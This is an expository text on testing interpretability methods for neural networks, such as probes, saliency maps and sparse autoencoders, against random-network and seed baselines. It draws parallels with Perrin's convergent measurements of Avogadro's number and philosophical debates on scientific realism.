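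An early test of this kind examined *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some of these maps still looked plausible after they had randomised the network's weights. A map that traces the outline of a bird will look sensible whether or not the network can recognise birds. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes one of several newer methods that pass this test, designed for image classifiers. Randomising the learned prototypes that the classifier uses to tell bird species apart cut its accuracy from 92% to 1.5%, and the correlation between the old and new explanations fell to zero. This shows that the explanations depend on what the network learned, though they could still describe it inaccurately.

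Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the salmon test on BERT, a language network. They gave it random weights, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

They propose a hypothesis test to catch such results:

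1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well the method's explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ null networks by randomising the weights, and apply the whole method afresh to each one, which gives $T_1,\dots,T_B$.
4. Count how many of the null networks do at least as well as the trained one, and calculate

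$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Méloux and colleagues used 20 null networks. If the trained network beats all of them, $\hat p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. If one null network does as well, $\hat p$ rises to $2/21$, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant at the 5% level.

They tried the test on three probes. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the network Pythia-160m, and the final layers clearly passed. The sentiment result shows that beating chance is too low a standard for a probe. It is weak evidence that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because a test with 20 random networks can easily miss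 a real difference, and the later layers did show a growing advantage.

### What a random network passes on

Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which received nothing from the photographs, a random BERT receives the whole sentence. It turns each word into numbers in a fixed though arbitrary way, so "awful" and "superb" still lead to different activations, and a probe trained on labelled examples can learn which is which. The probe's success therefore shows that information about sentiment is present, but not that the network learned to represent sentiment.

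The same problem affects SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest directions on each input (here 32) and set the rest to zero. They compared the trained networks with several random versions. In one, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they randomized the other weights but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

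To score an SAE, the researchers sampled 100 of its features. A separate language network wrote a description of each feature from the passages that activated it most. The language network then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the description to classify whether the marks showed where the feature was active. For the largest network, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smaller networks, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic that such scores could distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

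Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which each token received fresh random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores were close to chance. So scoring well requires some consistent structure, which text still has after passing through random weights. For example, if a layer only multiplies by a matrix $W$, it turns the input $2\mathbf{d}_1+3\mathbf{d}_2$ into $2W\mathbf{d}_1+3W\mathbf{d}_2$. The directions change, but an SAE can still find the same two strengths. In toy experiments, random networks with more complicated layers even seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or increasing sparsity matters more in language networks.

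Other researchers quickly pointed out a weakness in the scores. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one noted that SAEs on random networks still find features that respond to a single token, and "active on this token" is the easiest kind of description to verify. Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer network. Its researchers found single-token features for words such as "file" and "nature", along with features they could not make sense of, which fired on seemingly arbitrary selections of code or other contexts.

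Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They used *entropy* to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but in random networks it stayed lower. High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, however, because the pure-noise control also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something extra in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra.

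The difference can be large when the target is better defined. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports work by Karvonen and colleagues on networks trained to predict chess moves. The best SAEs on the trained network scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for SAEs on a random network. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, where rare words and phrases already correspond to concepts before any network processes them. But chess has some shortcuts of this kind too. Probes on the random network scored 0.89 at telling whether a player could still castle, because the answer correlates with how many moves have been played.

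Some methods also distinguish trained networks from random ones on ordinary language. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of an activation's raw dimensions. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained networks and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. An unsupervised search of the three random networks found only one feature in 600 attempts, and it responded to an incoherent mix of words including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

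### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

Researchers can use a random network to test whether training the network matters. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether training the SAE matters. They began with synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each artificial activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active directions.

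They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*,

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. A true direction counted as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine of at least about 0.8 with it, meaning an angle of no more than 37 degrees.

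When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. In a space with many nearly perpendicular directions, a sum of wrong ones can closely approximate almost any activation.

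Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its fixed limit on active directions leaves less room for alternative solutions. They had made the features independent, which real features probably are not, but TopK also did better on a separate benchmark with correlated features. A dictionary can contain useful information even when it is a poor match overall. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used trained SAE dictionaries as the starting point for an older method that repeatedly re-estimates directions and strengths. With 100 true features, the SAE dictionary's initial agreement with them was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.30 for a random start. With 5,000 or more features, neither starting point led to a good dictionary.

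Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose training was restricted. They used activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a language network, where each activation has 2,304 numbers, and dictionaries of 73,728 directions. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ at random values. In another, training could adjust these directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, they fixed the lists $\mathbf{e}_i$, which determine when each direction becomes active. They trained the rest of each SAE normally.

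They used three measures besides explained variance:

- *Interpretability.* A language network writes a description of a feature from its strongest passages. A second one then reads 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the description to say which they are. The score is its accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.
- *Sparse probing.* For a concept such as positive sentiment, researchers choose the one feature whose average strength differs most between examples and counterexamples. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only that feature.
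- *Causal editing.* Researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". Ideally the network then places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

On interpretability, a handicapped SAE scored 0.87 and a fully trained one 0.90. On sparse probing the figures were 0.69 and 0.72, and on causal editing 0.73 and 0.72. The last two pairs come from the BatchTopK type, for which the fuller results were:

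| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No handicapped SAE matched the trained one on every measure. The 0.69 for probing and the 0.73 for editing come from different versions, each of which did worse on the other test. Across three sites in two networks, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance, so it is fairer to call the results close than equal. Still, if a dictionary of random directions gets within 0.03 of a trained one on sparse probing, a good probing score is weak evidence that the SAE has found the network's own features. With 73,728 directions,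 one will probably overlap with sentiment by luck, and unlike the salmon's active voxels, it can keep working on new data.

The causal editing result is less damaging than it looks, because the version that matched the trained SAE could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can be 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction perpendicular to it. If the added direction is a real feature, the result has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of falling within the permitted range, but partial overlap could be enough for editing. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, and with fixed directions it was about 0.55. An edit that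 changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail on the target fact and leave all the others alone.

TopK lost its advantage on real activations, where its handicapped versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success on synthetic data probably resulted from the simplified set-up. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training handicapped versions alongside any new design and comparing them with it on each measure separately.

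At least one causal test does distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Makelov and colleagues studied how the network GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They checked whether changing a few SAE features had the same effect as patching in the activation from a sentence with different names. SAEs with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. A few random directions apparently can't reproduce the effect of the patch, even though researchers can often find a random direction that predicts sentiment.

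### Choosing the right comparison

Each null removes one thing and leaves the rest in place, so it can only test claims about what it removes.

| Claim | Comparison | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The activations are related to the labels at all | Shuffle the labels | The activations and the number of examples per label |
| Training put the property into the network | Randomise the network's weights | The inputs, the architecture and the method |
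| Training on particular material put it there | Train a similar network on something else | The same, plus the general effects of training |
| The SAE's learned directions matter | Give the SAE random directions | The trained network and its activations |

Shuffling labels takes the least work, but the resulting test can be far too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve equations from physics, where both the activations and the quantities being tested vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, so every quantity passed by more than five standard deviations. The study instead compares against untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds 95% of the results from those networks.

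A network trained on other material is often the most informative comparison. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests how well networks' activations predict human brain responses to language. Comparing trained networks with randomly weighted ones shows whether training adds anything beyond the architecture and the way the network splits up text. But the study mainly compares networks trained on simple stories with networks trained on computer code, because both go through the same training and evaluation.

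Failing a null test sometimes narrows a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a network on example answers shifts its activations by much more than the ordinary variation between training runs. The shift measured with a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) was about 16 standard deviations from what run-to-run noise would produce. A related measure that used random directions instead of the SAE's gave about 17. The shift is therefore real, but it is not evidence about SAE features, and detecting it does not require training an SAE. The labels for the shifted SAE features need separate support.

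A comparison can also fail because the measure is bad, which a null test alone may not reveal. A method that never finds anything passes every null test, so researchers also need cases where they know the object is present. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin ran such a check on a widely used set of SAE measures and advised against using two of them. On one of the two, 11 of 35 trained SAEs ranked above a dictionary made of true directions with exactly the right strengths.

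## Agreement between independent measurements

If several methods with little in common give the same value for an unobserved quantity, that value is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. The best-known example is the French physicist Jean Perrin's work between 1908 and 1913, which ended about a century of argument over whether atoms and molecules exist. Perrin measured *Avogadro's number*, $N$, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, called a mole. Two grams of hydrogen, 18 grams of water and 32 grams of oxygen each contain $N$ molecules.

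### Atoms without a size

Chemists had used the concept of atoms since John Dalton's theory of 1808, but they could work out only relative weights. They knew that a water molecule weighs nine times as much as the hydrogen in it, but not what either weighs. In a lecture that Chen and Hricko quote in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, Perrin pointed out that the laws of chemistry would stay the same if every atom were a thousand times smaller.

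Some physicists treated gases as swarms of tiny balls. If the balls are hard and smooth, a gas should need 1.67 times as much heat to warm up at constant pressure as at constant volume, but experiments gave 1.4. As van Fraassen (2008) recounts in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, James Clerk Maxwell thought in 1860 that this discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, whose measurements had led to inconsistent atomic weights, said in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. As late as 1901, Perrin himself regarded the choice between continuous matter and particles as a matter of taste.

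### Perrin's measurements

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw microscopic particles in water moving irregularly without stopping. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, describes how Louis Georges Gouy ruled out causes outside the liquid. The motion was the same at night in the country as by day near a busy street, so traffic was not shaking the particles. It continued after the liquid reached an even temperature and when Gouy cut the light a thousandfold. Neighbouring particles moved independently, whereas a current would have carried them along together. The remaining explanation was that molecules of the liquid were hitting the particles.

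Perrin assumed that a visible granule behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion as the molecules around it. He admitted that this was only plausible. If it is true, granules suspended in water should thin out with height as the atmosphere does, though over a fraction of a millimetre instead of several kilometres. He made tiny spheres of gamboge, a yellow pigment, and counted 13,000 of them at four levels 0.03 millimetres apart. From the bottom up, the relative numbers were 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. A constant ratio between levels would give 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

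The rate of thinning gives $N$:

$$N=\frac{RT\,\ln(n_0/n)}{\tfrac{4}{3}\pi a^3(\Delta-\delta)\,g\,h}.$$

Here $R$ is the gas constant, $T$ is the temperature, and $n_0$ and $n$ are the numbers of granules at two levels a height $h$ apart. The radius of a granule is $a$, the difference in density between granules and water is $\Delta-\delta$, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Perrin could measure every quantity on the right of the equation. His granules had a radius of 0.212 micrometres and were 0.2067 grams per cubic centimetre denser than water. At 20°C, a drop from 100 granules to 12 over a height of 90 micrometres gives an $N$ of about $7.1\times10^{23}$, close to Perrin's result of $7.05\times10^{23}$.

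Two more of his methods used Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of Brownian motion, which predicts how far a granule drifts and how much it rotates in a given time. If $N$ is $6\times10^{23}$, a granule half a micrometre in radius should typically drift about 5 micrometres in any one direction in 30 seconds. If $N$ were a hundred times larger, the granule would drift a tenth as far.

Other researchers' estimates had nothing to do with granules. One gram of radium shoots out about $3.4\times10^{10}$ helium atoms per second. Physicists could register these atoms one at a time, as flashes on a screen or as jerks of an electrical needle. In a year the same gram produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium, and a mole of gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres. So

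$$N\approx\frac{3.4\times10^{10}\times 31{,}536{,}000\times 22{,}400}{0.039}\approx 6.2\times10^{23}.$$

In 1913 Perrin listed thirteen determinations:

| Phenomenon | Values of $N$, in units of $10^{23}$ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Brownian motion | 6.83 (heights), 6.88 (drift), 6.5 (rotation), 6.9 (diffusion) |
| Scattering of light | 7.5 (fluids near their critical point), 6.0 (blue of the sky, marked as doubtful) |
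| Light from a hot furnace | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on small spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
| Radioactivity | 6.25 (charge), 6.4 (helium), 7.1 (radium lost), 6.0 (energy) |

The largest value is only 1.25 times the smallest.

### How unlikely was the agreement?

The usual argument from these results is that so many procedures would hardly have arrived at the same number of molecules if molecules did not exist. To see how strong this is, suppose there are no molecules, and that each procedure could have given any value across ten orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. A factor of two covers a fraction $r=(\log_{10}2)/10\approx0.0301$ of that range. The chance that the largest of $n$ independent results is at most twice the smallest is

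$$P_n=n\,r^{\,n-1}-(n-1)\,r^{\,n}.$$

Suppose each method gave an unrelated value for Avogadro's number, $N$, with all values across ten orders of magnitude equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The chance that all the results would agree within a factor of two is about 6% for two methods, 1 in 375 for three, and $7\times10^{-18}$ for thirteen. Ten orders of magnitude is a generous range, since physicists already had rough estimates of $N$ and could have leaned towards them. Even if every result had been bound to fall within a single order of magnitude, the chance for thirteen methods would be only about 5 in a million.

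Independence matters much more than the width of the range. Suppose that the methods in each row of the table share an assumption that would make them agree with one another even if it were false. There are then six independent results instead of thirteen, and the chance of agreement rises to about 1 in 7 million. An assumption shared by all thirteen methods would do far more damage. If $q$ is the probability that such an assumption would produce agreement without any molecules, then

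$$P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{no molecules})=q+(1-q)P_{13}.$$

With $q$ at 1%, the result is almost exactly 1%, and adding a fourteenth method with the same assumption would not reduce it. Someone who had given molecules a 10% chance of being real would raise that to about 92%, a big change but still far from certainty.

Stathis Psillos puts Perrin's argument in a similar form. As Chen and Hricko explain, this version requires that the existence of molecules was not very improbable to begin with. Psillos thinks Perrin met this requirement by eliminating other explanations of Brownian motion.

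Wesley Salmon, in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984), treated the case as an argument for a common cause. When two things occur together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other, something else probably causes both. Suppose a restaurant serves bad fish on 5% of days, and that each diner falls ill with probability 0.8 on those days and 0.02 on others. A given diner then falls ill 5.9% of the time, so two unconnected diners would both fall ill about 0.35% of the time. In fact two who eat there on the same day both fall ill about 3.2% of the time, nine times as often. The fish ($C$) accounts for the whole connection between the two illnesses ($A$ and $B$), because once we know whether the fish was bad, they are independent:

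$$P(A\wedge B\mid C)=P(A\mid C)\,P(B\mid C).$$

Gamboge granules and decaying radium do not affect each other, yet measurements on them give similar values for Avogadro's number. Wesley Salmon attributes this agreement to a common cause, which is that matter consists of molecules. But a false assumption used in every calculation would also be a common cause, so agreement alone does not establish which one produced it.

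### Robustness and shared errors

William Wimsatt made this kind of reasoning a general criterion of reality in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He called a result *robust* if several independent ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it lead to the same answer. Psychologists use a related idea, convergent validity, for their tests. Wimsatt required the methods to fail independently. If each of three methods misleads researchers 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three do so together 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% if one fault causes all the failures. He warned that methods can look independent while sharing an unnoticed fault.

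Perrin's height measurements probably shared an error. Five series gave an average of 6.9, in the units of the table. The most careful of the five gave 7.0, and a sixth, which he considered more accurate still, gave 7.05. The modern value is 6.02, so the repeated measurements agreed closely on a figure about 15% too high. Since the height formula contains the cube of the radius, underestimating the granules' radius by 5% would be enough to explain an error of this size.

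Einstein noticed that Perrin's values were higher than the one Max Planck had obtained from the light given off by hot bodies, and suspected that Perrin had misjudged the size of the granules. Perrin had measured the radius in two ways, which gave 0.212 and 0.213 micrometres, so if Einstein was right, both methods shared an error. The rotation formula also contains the cube of the radius, and the drift formula contains the radius itself. The four estimates from radioactivity, which do not depend on granules, average 6.4. The thirteen results are therefore better evidence that molecules exist than that any particular value is right. Eleven of them are above the modern figure, and the average of all thirteen is about 10% too high.

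In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko argues that the bare appeal to coincidence leaves out much of what made Perrin's case convincing. The numerical agreement was close, the methods relied on different theories and had separate origins, and some were reliable in their own right. When results disagreed, physicists could eventually explain why. In *Jean Perrin and the Philosophers' Stories*, Coko (2019) adds that Perrin used the agreement to support the methods' assumptions as well as the values. This makes sense if the assumptions differ, because several unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to produce the same number.

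Robert Hudson denies that agreement played this role. He argues that Perrin trusted the height measurements most and used them to calibrate the rest. Hudson may be right about how Perrin worked, but the height measurements were 13 to 17% too high. Physicists who relied on them as the standard would have needed another method to discover the error.

### What did Perrin establish?

Van Fraassen thinks that Perrin gave the quantities in the theory an *empirical grounding*, and that philosophers are wrong to describe this as proof that a hidden reality exists. Empirical grounding has two parts. *Determinability* requires that measurements can, under some conditions, fix the value of each significant quantity, and *concordance* requires that different ways of fixing it give the same value.

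Both are relative to a theory. For example, if two weights hang over a pulley and the heavier one falls with a third of the acceleration due to gravity, it has twice the mass of the other. That calculation assumes Newton's laws, so a critic of Newton might call it circular, but measurements that assume a theory can still contradict it. Suppose that pressure times volume equals a constant times temperature, according to a gas law. A gas with pressure 2, volume 3 and temperature 30 gives a constant of 0.2. If the pressure then becomes 3 and the volume 1, the temperature has to be 15, and a temperature of 11 would refute the law. Clark Glymour proposed that measurements count as evidence for a theory only if they could have contradicted it in this way, and van Fraassen adopts this condition.

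Van Fraassen interprets the nineteenth-century complaints about atoms as being that nobody could determine their properties consistently. Even Dumas, who wanted to erase the word "atom", believed that the chemists' "atoms" were groups of molecules. Van Fraassen adds that Perrin assumed from the start that particles exist, and treated them as hard elastic balls in his calculations although other physicists had already shown this model was inadequate. On this reading, Perrin settled that atomic models were a better direction for physics than their rivals.

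Perrin himself explained that eliminating Avogadro's number, $N$, from his thirteen equations removes the molecules and leaves twelve relations among observable quantities. A physicist can use one of them to calculate how fast tiny spheres will spread through water from a measurement of the yellow light emitted by a furnace of molten iron. Someone who believes only that the theory is empirically adequate can accept all twelve relations, but lacks the explanation that molecules provide for why the furnace's light and the spheres' motion are related.

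Penelope Maddy had argued that atoms were part of the best available theory before Perrin, but that scientists had not fully confirmed them until after his work. In *On the question of realism* (2020), her reply to van Fraassen, she points out that some scientists of Perrin's day regarded atoms as a useful fiction and doubted that anyone could know about unobservable things. Perrin's results removed those doubts, so whether atoms are real was a dispute within science that evidence resolved. When asked why she believes in atoms, Maddy's ideal inquirer cites Brownian motion, cloud chambers and electron microscopes rather than a general theory of what science aims at.

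Van Fraassen and Maddy are partly answering different questions. Van Fraassen's dispute with realists is about the aim of science, but he concedes that it would be moot if evidence could establish that unobservable things exist. Maddy thinks evidence has established this. Her position is stronger on molecules, because van Fraassen's account of what physicists were trying to do gives no specific reason to doubt now that molecules exist.

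Chen and Hricko are realists about only part of what Perrin believed. They argue that his work justified belief in atoms and molecules as unobservable, separate particles, and little more, because separate things can be counted and Perrin found a way to count these particles. They call this criterion *experimental determination of number per unit*. It is neither necessary nor sufficient for reality in general, since characters in a novel are countable too, but they note that nobody ever measured the number of caloric or phlogiston particles in a gram of anything. Other parts of the theory were idealisations that Perrin used as tools, such as perfectly elastic molecules, or claims that his experiments did not test, such as his descriptions of the atoms of an element as identical and indivisible. Both descriptions turned out to be false.

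This restraint fits what happened later, because researchers kept the particles and the count but changed much of the theory around them. The weak point in Chen and Hricko's criterion is that the count depends on equations they do not ask anyone to believe. A single count could be an artefact of its equation. It becomes convincing when methods with different equations give the same count, so their criterion seems to depend on the argument from agreement.

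### Features that depend on the random seed

If a direction found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) belongs to the network, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained SAEs that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the starting weights, and then matched the directions each SAE had found. SAEs with about 131,000 directions, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their directions across seeds.

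In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) varied the dictionary size of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A canonical set of units would be complete, and none of its members would break down into simpler ones. When they added directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. Others carried much the same information as directions the smaller dictionary already had.

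However, a larger dictionary can give a combination of directions its own entry, so it is not necessarily closer to the true units. Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the dictionary directions of another SAE and found that many of those directions could be broken down further. A direction for "Einstein", for example, split into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The training loss does not indicate which dictionary size is right.

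The largest study of seeds so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), measures the stability of each feature separately. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language network whose activations have 768 numbers. Each SAE had 16,384 directions, of which 64 could be active at once. The SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The researchers counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if some direction there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it, and defined its stability as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs in which it reappeared.

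A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. But it is not a strict test of whether two directions are the same, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between them. Two SAEs could each contain a match for the same feature even if the two matching directions were at right angles to each other.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were *stable*, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%. A separate comparison across networks found 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size. About 8% of the features were still unstable after training on ten times as much data as in the main experiment.

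Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the network's next-word predictions much more than removing unstable ones. Stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. They also built new dictionaries from features pooled across many SAEs. After brief further training, a dictionary of the most stable features reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, while a dictionary of the least stable ones did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

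Descriptions of the features generated by a language network fit this pattern. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", and stable ones more often to meaning or grammar. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

SAE training rewards good reconstruction, so a direction that accounts for a lot of the activations is easier to find from any starting point, and removing it also does more damage. The importance of stable features is therefore not entirely independent evidence for them. Their effect on next-word predictions is better evidence because the SAE was not trained on those predictions.

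### Direction, subspace or neither

A feature that does not reappear may still describe something in the network. Suppose one SAE finds the three perpendicular directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another finds

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

These are also perpendicular and have length one. The highest cosine between the two sets is $2/3$, so at a threshold of 0.7 none of the features match. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, called a *subspace* when it lies inside a larger one. Either set can build the activation $(1,1,1)$ exactly, using a strength of 1 for each direction, so the loss is the same. Only on other activations could one set have a lower loss. For example, the first SAE would have a lower loss on $(1,0,0)$, because it can build that activation from a single direction.

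Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They measured how well the main dimensions occupied by one SAE's unstable features captured the unstable features of another. These dimensions did almost as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions. But some overlap between SAEs is inevitable because the subspace is large. By their measure, the unstable features fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for equally large sets of stable features. A 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction.

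A second test gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on other SAEs. It scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. Unstable features therefore come from a recognisable region of the space, although their individual directions differ from run to run.

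They then built artificial data with known features. Each activation was a vector of 32 numbers, the sum of 8 out of 100 possible features. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly. The other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 25%, although the SAEs recovered their plane better than chance.

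This experiment shows that crowding in a small subspace is enough to cause instability. Each of the 20 features was real, because the researchers had put them there, yet the SAEs failed to identify them. So when SAEs reproduce a subspace but not the directions within it, it would be a mistake to infer that only the subspace is real.

For a stable feature, then, the single direction is a reasonable candidate for something in the network, at least to within the angle that counts as a match. For an unstable feature, the evidence supports only the subspace, and even that is a weak claim, because a subspace covering more than half the dimensions cannot be the network's representation of any one thing. It could contain many separate directions that SAEs fail to tell apart, or concepts that need several dimensions each. Usha Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that a concept that needs several dimensions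 can have several equally valid SAE descriptions, in which case it would be a mistake to look for its one true direction. For some unstable features, neither the direction nor the subspace may correspond to anything in the network, since Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers every unstable feature. As in Chen and Hricko's position on Perrin, one can believe that a region has structure without believing in the particular parts that a theory or an SAE divides it into.

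### Two runs are not two methods

Even a feature that reappears in all 95 other SAEs has passed only a limited test. The runs had the same data, architecture and loss, so any error that comes from these will recur in every run. For example, some SAEs have a penalty that makes them underestimate strengths whatever the seed. Perrin's six series of height measurements had the same limitation. They agreed to within a few per cent because they all used one method, and they also shared its error. In the earlier formula, changing the seed reduces the part of the probability that comes from chance but leaves $q$, the probability of a shared mistake, unchanged.

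Repeated uses of a method can also agree because the method allows few different results. At nearly the same number of active directions, 81% of features were stable in SAEs with the older type of penalty, compared with 52% in SAEs that keep the 64 strongest directions. Only 0.3% of the older type's features were unstable. The network and the layer were the same, so the difference comes from the SAEs. The older type also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of their variance instead of 89%.

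The seed test does detect more than this kind of self-agreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, so the stability of the original features depends on what the network learned. But this control does not show whether the network uses these directions or SAEs consistently impose their own division on its activations.

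Agreement between different types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be somewhat better evidence than agreement between SAEs of the same type, because their penalties differ. But all SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few directions. A probe does not need that assumption and is trained on labelled examples, so if a probe for French text and an SAE trained without labels found the same direction, a fault in the SAE's penalty would be an unlikely explanation. Both methods still look for directions, and both could be detecting a property of the text that the network never uses. Ruling that out requires a method that can fail for a different reason, such as steering along the direction and checking whether the network's output changes in the way the label would lead researchers to expect.

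## Manipulation as evidence that something exists

Several instruments can agree about a thing that has no effect on anything else. Researchers can test for such effects by changing the supposed object and checking whether something else changes. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought this kind of test gives the best reason to believe in things nobody can see.

Hacking traced his own realism to an experiment at Stanford University. Physicists there were looking for free quarks, particles with a charge one third or two thirds that of an electron. They suspended a small superconducting niobium ball in a magnetic field and gradually changed its electric charge. An ordinary ball's charge changes in whole units of the electron's charge and passes through zero, but the charge of a ball with a stray quark on it would skip zero, going for example from +1/3 to −2/3. A physicist told Hacking that they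 sprayed the ball with electrons to lower its charge and with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, to raise it. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real."

The quarks were still hypothetical in this experiment, whereas the physicists took the electrons for granted. *Manipulative success and the unreal* (Gelfert, 2003) explains that Hacking thinks we come to accept an entity by using it as a tool rather than by making it the main object of observation.

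### Entity realism

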